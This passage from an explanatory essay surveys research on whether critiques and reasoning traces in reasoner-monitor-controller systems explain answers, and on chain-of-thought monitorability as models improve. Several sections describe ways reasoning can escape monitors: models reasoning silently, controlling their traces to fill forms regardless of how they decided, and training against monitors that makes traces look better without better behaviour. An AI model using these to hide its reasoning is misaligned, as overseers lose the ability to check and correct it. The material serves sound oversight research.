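The researchers also trained models on traces with some of the text shuffled. A model trained with 10% shuffling solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, although none of the traces it wrote passed the check. A model trained on clean traces solved 58.0%, and one trained with 30% shuffling solved only 27.8%. So the written steps can help a model reach an answer without being a correct derivation of it.

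Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens, which reads the network's intermediate activity as if the network were about to produce its next word. If the right answer had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as committed to it. They also checked whether the text had already stated that answer.

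Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied far more between tasks than between models. It reached 91% for one model on logic problems with an explicit structure and fell to 4% for another on a planning task.

Of about 168,000 recorded mismatches, 58.0% were steps that barely changed the internal signal. Typically, the model's answer was already fixed, but the text continued as though the question were still open. Replacing the text of such steps with other text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If one of those steps reads "let me double-check the second product", it looks like a critique, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

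This is more direct evidence than a count of repeated answers, but the signal is only a proxy. It tracks the probability of the right answer, so it can't show when a model has committed to a wrong one, which is what a critique is supposed to change. Later steps may also contribute in ways the signal doesn't measure.

### What separate calls add

Testing whether a critique mattered is hard in a single chain of thought. If "that seems like a lot" were deleted from the single-stream answer to the pens problem, "24 times 3 is 62" would still be in the model's context, and the model could detect the error again.

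When the roles are separate calls to a model, the designer chooses what each call receives. In MC²'s equations, the second attempt receives only the problem and the controller's feedback, so the monitor's report can affect it only through that feedback. An outsider can test the feedback's effect by deleting or replacing it and running the reasoner again on the same problem. If the answers stay the same, the feedback made no difference, even if it sounds apt.

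This is the strongest argument for using separate roles to explain answers, because labels within a single text don't offer the same control. It establishes only that the question is testable, and a test could still show that the critique had no effect.

The argument also requires that the reasoner can learn of an error only through the message. In MC² as printed, a coach rewrites the guidance before it reaches the reasoner, so the coach's note is the text to replace. Rethlas's generator keeps its context between rounds, so it can find an error by rereading its own work. MERA writes its reasoning and control passages in one stream, so the argument barely applies to it.

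*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for this idea from before reasoning models became common. It compared three ways for an early Claude model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote smaller questions and their answers within a single text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each smaller question in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

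For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates a subquestion about when each band formed. Separate calls return 1996 and 2004, and a final call uses the two dates to answer yes. If the user has hinted that the answer is no, the prompts for the calls that look up the dates don't contain the hint.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
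|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed when a step was corrupted (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column is useful here because it has labelled parts without separate calls. Labelling alone tripled the share of answers that depended on the written steps, and separating the calls added only a little more. But only separating the calls protected the model from the user's hint, and it lowered accuracy by about four points. The researchers never saw the model mention the hint in its reasoning, so a reader of the labelled text would not have known that the hint had affected the answer.

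The final call still received the original question and the hint, so the hint could influence the answer without going through the written reasoning. This may explain the remaining 9.2 points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues separated questions rather than critiques, so their results support the general approach but don't show that it works for a monitor.

### When the message is not the cause

A retry can succeed on its own, because a language model samples its answers and a new sample may be better. *Reflexion*'s method of writing a lesson after each failure therefore has to be compared with plain retries. *VRL-Bench* (2026) made that comparison on computer tasks with up to six attempts. On a shopping task, the lessons raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. Lessons beat plain retries in four of six combinations of model and task. In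 all six, a log would contain runs in which a sensible lesson came just before a success, so that sequence alone doesn't show that the lesson helped.

The message may also have no effect on the receiving model's answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate record into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry solution by marking a list of items true or false, and the marks determine the grade. The researchers flipped some marks and asked for the grade again. A model that relied on the list would have changed the grade to match.

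The twelve models often failed to follow edits to the written record. On three of the four tasks, their answers matched the record before the edit about 18 to 23 percentage points more often, on average, than they matched it both before and after. When the largest model, Qwen3-235B, predicted what a short program would return, its answer agreed with its own written record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but with an edited record only 17% of the time. It probably didn't need the record because it could work out the result from the program itself. Somov and colleagues conclude that such records serve as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

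A model is sometimes right to ignore a message. A good reasoner should disregard a false alarm, for example, and a model that can see the program should arguably return the correct result even if someone has put a mistake in the record. Unfortunately, the models followed edits that introduced errors more reliably than edits that corrected them. This problem largely disappeared when an external program calculated the answer from the record, which is another advantage of a controller that follows a fixed rule.

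Even a message that causes a correction reveals little about the computation that produced it. Suppose the monitor in the pens example solves the whole problem internally, gets 28, compares this with the reasoner's 38, and only then searches for a plausible fault to report. Its report that 24 × 3 is 72 would be true and would probably lead to the right answer, but it would not explain why the monitor flagged the reasoner's work. Replacing the message can show how it affects the next call, but not what happens inside each call.

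### A test that swaps the critique

An experiment can separate the effect of a critique's content from the effect of trying again. It starts by running the reasoner and monitor once on many problems and saving everything. The researchers keep the problems on which the first answer was wrong and the monitor correctly reported the error. From that saved point, they run the same retry in three ways:

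- with the real critique;
- with a critique of some other problem, in the same format and of similar length;
- with no critique.

Everything else has to stay the same. In particular, the reasoner must see its failed attempt in all three conditions or in none, because seeing the attempt can itself affect the retry.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a careful version of this design to study safety in teams of agents. It freezes the work up to the point where a coordinator sends a message, then delivers the original message, a blank message, a neutral text with the same number of words, or the original under a different sender's name. In a fifth condition, the message arrives only after the receiving agent has committed to its action, so it can't influence that action.

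The table shows three possible outcomes for a sample of 200 wrong first answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Answers corrected, out of 200 | No critique | Irrelevant critique | Real critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| System C | 60 | 60 | 110 |

In system A, every correction comes from sampling a new answer, and the critiques don't help. In system B, receiving a critique helps regardless of its content, which may be how the "wait, we need to reconsider" cue works. The monitor's findings help the reasoner only in system C. The logs of all three systems would look much the same, with a correct objection followed by a correct answer.

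Even in system C, the critique doesn't explain every correction. Let a be the share of answers that the retry corrects with the real critique and b the share it corrects with an irrelevant one. The share of corrections that depended on the content of the critique is then at least

(a − b) / a = (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.55 ≈ 45%

The share is exactly 45% if the real critique never spoiled a retry that would otherwise have succeeded. In that case, an irrelevant critique would have worked as well in more than half of the corrected traces.

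To explain a particular trace, researchers would have to repeat its retry. Suppose that in the pens example, again with invented numbers, the reasoner reached 28 in 19 of 20 retries with the real critique and in 6 of 20 with an irrelevant one. A gap that large would be good evidence that the critique mattered in this case.

A false critique can give even clearer evidence. If the monitor's message gave 24 × 3 as 82, and the reasoner then answered 18, hardly anything except the message could explain that answer. Such a test also distinguishes a reasoner that uses the details of a critique from one that treats it as a general warning.

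The test doesn't need much compute. Running 200 problems 20 times in each of the three conditions takes 12,000 calls. At the 625 tokens that MC² reports for a single chain of thought, that is about 7.5 million tokens, or roughly nine runs of the full MC² system on MATH-500.

### What the closest experiments found

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a system with a separate reasoner, monitor and controller. Several studies from 2026 ran similar experiments, and those that used small programming models give the least support to written critiques.

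Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave Qwen models 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

| Tasks solved (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts, with no information about the failure | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
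| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

With test results, the smallest model gained about 12 points over its first attempt. But fresh attempts gained more, and the test results were never significantly better than a bare notice that the program was wrong. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. In *Feedback That Backfires*, small agents were similarly much less likely to repeat a failed tool call when the transcript showed a different failed call in its place.

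The harm from seeing a failed attempt shrank as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The result is therefore a poor guide to frontier models, but it does show how misleading the usual comparison with a single attempt can be.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found more value in the content of feedback. It used even smaller models and 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The published differences imply that the models solved 8 cases when they saw only their failed program, 11 when they also received generic advice, and 26 when facts from the tests replaced that advice in the same format. But fresh attempts without the failed program also solved 26, so the facts only made up for the harm of showing it. The advantage of facts over generic advice reversed in a small second sample, so it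 may not be robust.

Some studies outside programming have found that content matters more. With *SRPO* (2026), a training method based on written reflections, performance on AIME 2024 fell to the baseline level when the reflections came from other problems, although the format was the same. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate critique stage improved results in most settings, with gains of two to three points on two benchmarks for one mathematics model. That study compared having a critique with not having one, so it is weaker evidence about content than swapping in critiques of other problems would be.

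Critiques of right answers need their own test, since false corrections may have a different cause from true ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) examined 20 right answers from each of several models. Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of its 20. In a further test on GPT-5.2 and an older GPT-4 model, right answers changed because the prompt stated that the model had previously been wrong. A critique of the reasoning without that statement changed none. The samples are tiny, but the result suggests that a monitor's verdict can change an answer independently of the reasons given for it, in which case those reasons would not explain the change.

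*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a three-role system. One model drafted an answer and passed it to a second, which also had the evidence it needed to answer. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and either hid the first model's message, showed it, or reversed its conclusion. They tested five receiving models on five sets of questions about documents and databases.

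The receivers clearly used the content of the messages. The researchers reversed the messages' conclusions in 11 combinations of model and question set. In all 11, changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered accuracy, and changing a wrong one to a right one raised it. Of 2,667 questions that the receivers could answer alone, they got 297 (11%) wrong after reading the message. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined closely, the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. A second attempt alone didn't explain the changes from right to wrong. With GPT-4o-mini on database questions, 17 right answers became wrong with the message, and 2 did when the model tried again without it.

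Gong and colleagues also ran a test much like a critique swap on drafts that were wrong. Telling the receiver where the error was improved results the most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. This is good evidence that a specific, correct critique can do more than prompt another try. However, the researchers used the known answers to locate the errors, so the experiment shows only what a perfect monitor could contribute.

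Two annotators read 60 traces in which a receiver had given up a right answer, and agreed almost perfectly that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence but followed the sender's wrong answer. Someone who read only the receiver's reasoning would have found the right evidence and a conclusion that didn't follow from it. Comparing runs with and without the sender's message showed that the message had changed the answer.

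## Does the transparency last as models improve?

Every test in the previous section starts from a written message, and a better model may need to write less. In the pens example, a weak model can't reach 28 without first writing that there are 24 pens and that 24 × 3 is 72. A strong model can work out 28 internally and add those lines afterwards or leave them out.

Researchers call the amount of reasoning a model can do in one pass its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model has to write down reasoning that exceeds this depth, but reasoning that fits within it doesn't have to appear in the text.

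In a three-role system, the monitor and the controller would probably lose transparency first. Checking a multiplication or choosing between PATCH and RESTART usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a less capable model can do it without writing out its reasoning. The report "No error found" would look the same whether the monitor had checked every step or none. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. The monitor's report is legible, but its coverage may be close to zero.

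### Harder problems without written working

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

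One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote no working but solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was estimated at about 6 minutes.

Most of the experiments on roles and critiques used grade-school or competition problems, many of which would take a strong student far less than 40 minutes. A model like Astra could probably solve them without a written trace, so results from older models may overstate how much Astra's trace would reveal. But a proof that takes a system several days, as with Liu's research problems, won't fit into a single computation with no written steps. Written reasoning should therefore stay necessary longest on the hardest problems, although models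 can solve increasingly hard problems without it.

A model that can work silently may not always do so. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, also points out that models may be getting safer while they get harder for outsiders to monitor.

### The link to pretraining

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models as possible causes of the decline. Its two proxies for monitorability are how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain.

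Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes of architecture also helped. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

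One plausible reason for the link is that much human writing leaves out the working. To predict the number after "her change was", a model has to calculate it before writing the next token. Pretraining rewards that ability whenever a text gives a result without its derivation.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and calls on all frontier laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. The evidence is a strong correlation. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and design, so perplexity may partly stand in for general progress.

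The trend would still be hard to avoid. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes better prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. If developers most want to improve prediction, and silent reasoning improves with it, they will lose some transparency without anyone trying to hide anything.

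The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The two findings may come from different kinds of training, but the earlier one is no longer a safe reason for optimism. Controllability also hasn't changed uniformly across models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) noted in October that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model.

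Controllability matters for separate roles because each role has a format. A model that controls its text well can fill in the monitor's three fields correctly however it reached its verdict, so a correctly completed form becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

OpenAI calls the two proxies imperfect but concludes that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Separate calls offer some protection, because the message between two roles will still exist even when the work inside each call isn't written out. But a stronger reasoner may find the error without the message, and then the message explains less about the correction.

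### Rewards for agreement

Prompted systems like MC² do not change the model's weights, but when developers train the roles, the reward can change what the model writes. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the written reasoning look better without improving the behaviour, as happened in a small Google training run that Cheng cites.

Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that training final answers to look good may affect the reasoning before them, since the same weights usually produce both. The same concern applies to any system in which one model fills all the roles. MERA's training updates the model only on tokens in control passages, but those updates change weights that also produce the reasoning passages.

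A developer might reward the reasoner and the monitor for agreeing, on the theory that a good attempt should pass the monitor's check. Agreement can rise because the reasoner makes fewer mistakes or because the monitor objects to fewer of them. The table uses invented numbers and starts from the earlier example monitor, which flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the last column, the monitor flags 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

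| Per 1,000 problems | Before training | Better reasoner | More lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 950 | 700 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 | 30 | 90 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 95 | 35 |
| Total flags | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Wrong answers without a flag | 120 | 20 | 210 |

Training halves the number of flags in both cases, so the traces would show the same improvement in agreement. However, only 20 wrong answers get past the monitor with the better reasoner, while 210 get past the lenient monitor, more than before training. The results in the last column could also occur if the monitor were unchanged but the text it read became more persuasive.

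The developer can tell these cases apart by checking answers against a source outside the pair, such as known solutions, human experts or a monitor that was not used in the training. The reward can also include such a check, as it does for the final critiques in Stepwise Think-Critique.

It isn't clear how much pressure would do damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, largely accepted that conclusion. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

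Some training may even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain of thought C reduces uncertainty about the output A:

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

H is uncertainty in bits. If 28 and 38 seem equally likely before someone reads the working, H(A) is 1 bit. If the working makes it certain that the model will answer 28, H(A | C) is 0 and the working supplies the whole bit. If the working fits both answers equally well, it supplies 0 bits.

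This reward requires neither correct answers nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because it had been trained to compress its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

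The result is promising for the messages between roles, where a developer could reward a critique for helping to predict the next attempt. But a false critique can also be predictive. For example, "24 × 3 is 82" would predict an answer of 18 very well if the reasoner followed it. Somebody would still have to check whether the critique was right, because the reward only measures whether it is connected to the output.

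### The price of writing everything down

MC² writes out three roles instead of one, which took about two and a half times as many tokens per problem as a single chain of thought. Users pay for these tokens and wait for them, so even if models keep reasoning the same way, developers have a reason to get the benefit of criticism without having the model write it out.

One way to do that is to build criticism into the model's weights by training it with written critiques, then having it answer without them. Two earlier results suggest this can work. Stepwise Think-Critique was about equally accurate with its critiques switched off, and the models that Kang and colleagues trained on reflections improved mainly in their first answers.

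In the pens example, successful training of this kind would remove the first row of the table. The model would write that 24 × 3 is 72 straight away, so the trace would be shorter and easier to read, but it would contain no wrong attempt, objection or decision to restart. If the model then made a mistake on another problem, a reader couldn't tell whether an internal check had missed it or had detected it without changing the answer. Separate monitor and controller entries were meant to distinguish these two failures.

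Developers can go further and replace the written steps. A looped language model, also described as having recurrent depth, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. This adds depth without adding text. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. The implicit chains of thought that Zhuang and colleagues propose for MC² would have a similar effect.

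*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines how a monitor's performance changes as two looped models called Ouro run more loops on eight tasks. For most tasks, the visible reasoning stayed about the same length. Across 32 comparisons between four loops and eight, changes in monitorability weren't significantly correlated with changes in length. A reader therefore can't judge how much a looped model has left out from the length of its visible reasoning.

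Such a model's intermediate results don't appear in its text. If it calculated 62 in one loop and used it to get 38 in the next, even a complete log of its text might contain only 38. Labels can't recover the missing step because the model never wrote it down.

Developers can also pay for longer reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reading it could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be more monitorable, but at a higher total cost. Whether traces stay informative will depend partly on how many developers accept that cost.

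### Monitors that read activations

If the text leaves out too much, a monitor can instead read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much activations reveal about a solution in progress.

The researchers prompted three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the activations just before each of these markers and the final answer marker. Each recording is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the points for one solution form a path.

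Simple classifiers could identify from a point which step the model had reached, usually with over 90% accuracy. The early parts of the paths looked the same for right and wrong solutions. The average distance from step 1 to step 2 was 170.1 for right solutions and 169.8 for wrong ones, but between the last step and the answer marker it was 115.0 for right solutions and 101.6 for wrong ones.

Before the model wrote its answer, another classifier used the late part of the path to predict whether that answer would be wrong. On new grade-school problems, it had a 0.87 chance, at the best layer, of rating a random wrong solution as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5, and activations from the first steps scored only 0.63. Long solutions are more often wrong, but length didn't explain the result. Counting the steps scored 0.65, and the classifier still scored 0.85 after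 the researchers balanced the lengths.

The score fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on grade-school problems when the model could choose its own format. So the classifier seems to have learned what errors look like in only one setting, and a developer would have to retrain and test it for each new use. The experiments also covered only one family of models.

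### Turning a warning into a correction

Sun and colleagues also used the classifier as a monitor. When it predicted a wrong answer, the system inserted another "Step" marker in place of the answer marker, so the model kept working. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions the classifier flagged but made 14 right ones wrong, for a net accuracy gain of 0.91 points.

The system intervened in 12.3% of 1,319 problems, or about 162, so roughly 72 of the flagged solutions were right. That makes 56% of the flags correct, with a repair rate of 26/90, or 29%, and a damage rate of 14/72, or 19%. By Hegde's formula, retrying helps only if the share of correct flags is above

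0.19 / (0.29 + 0.19) ≈ 40%

The classifier cleared that threshold, which is why the gain was positive, but most of the detected errors remained. The choice of which solutions to interrupt clearly mattered on these problems. Inserting the marker in every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and inserting "Wait, let me double check" in every solution lowered it by 30.5 points.

A second method changes the activations directly. The researchers averaged the paths of correct solutions to get a reference point μⱼ for each step j. If zⱼ is the model's current position, after compression to fewer dimensions, its deviation is

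δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

When this deviation or the running total of earlier ones exceeds a threshold, the system nudges the activations towards the reference point. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. At least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right. The seven-step percentages are consistent with a sample of 65 problems. If that was the sample size, the gain is only five more right answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

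When a controller corrects the model with a nudge, the text that follows reads as though the model had continued normally, with no objection or second attempt. A reader won't know that the controller acted unless the system logs each intervention.

### What a number can explain

The classifier's warning is useful to the controller but gives a person very little to check. In the pens example, the classifier might rate the first attempt as 90% likely to be wrong, but it couldn't show that 24 × 3 is 72. The timing of the warning doesn't help locate the error either, because the classifier works best just before the answer.

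In 2025, researchers at Meta tried to get closer to explaining why a reasoning step is wrong, using a method called circuit-based reasoning verification. They replaced parts of a model with components that have more interpretable features, then drew a graph for each reasoning step showing which features influenced which others. They trained a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, so this method also has trouble transferring from one kind to another.

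A graph can suggest what caused an error. In one faulty calculation, a feature associated with multiplication was active too early. When the researchers suppressed it, the model did the operations in the right order and corrected the step. This is better evidence about the cause than a written critique can offer, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the result change. But a person needs training to read such a graph, and the interpretable components only approximate the original network.

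Monitors that read activations can need much less compute than monitors that read text. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a text-reading verifier with 7 billion parameters, but also tests ReProbe, which reads activations and has about 20 million. The system gives each proposed step two scores before accepting it. V estimates whether the step is correct, and Q estimates whether the solution is still likely to succeed. In the simplest version, the system accepts the step with probability V × Q. A step that merely restates the problem might get 0.9 for V and 0.4 for Q, giving it a 36% chance of acceptance.

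Here the scores show something that a report of errors would leave out, because restating the problem isn't a mistake. But they don't explain why the solution looks unpromising. If a developer saved the rejected steps with their scores, an outsider could see which steps scored low and recompute how likely each rejection was, but would still have to work out why they scored low.

Activations could also help test the written record. Sun and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that reasoning may be unfaithful when the text sounds correct but the activations are far from their usual path. This mismatch could help people find the traces that most need a replay or a closer reading, even if it didn't show what had happened in them.

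Their method still depends on written reasoning because it uses the step markers to decide where to read the activations. It was worst at predicting errors when the model chose its own format. If models stop writing down their steps, monitors of this kind will need another way to choose where to read.
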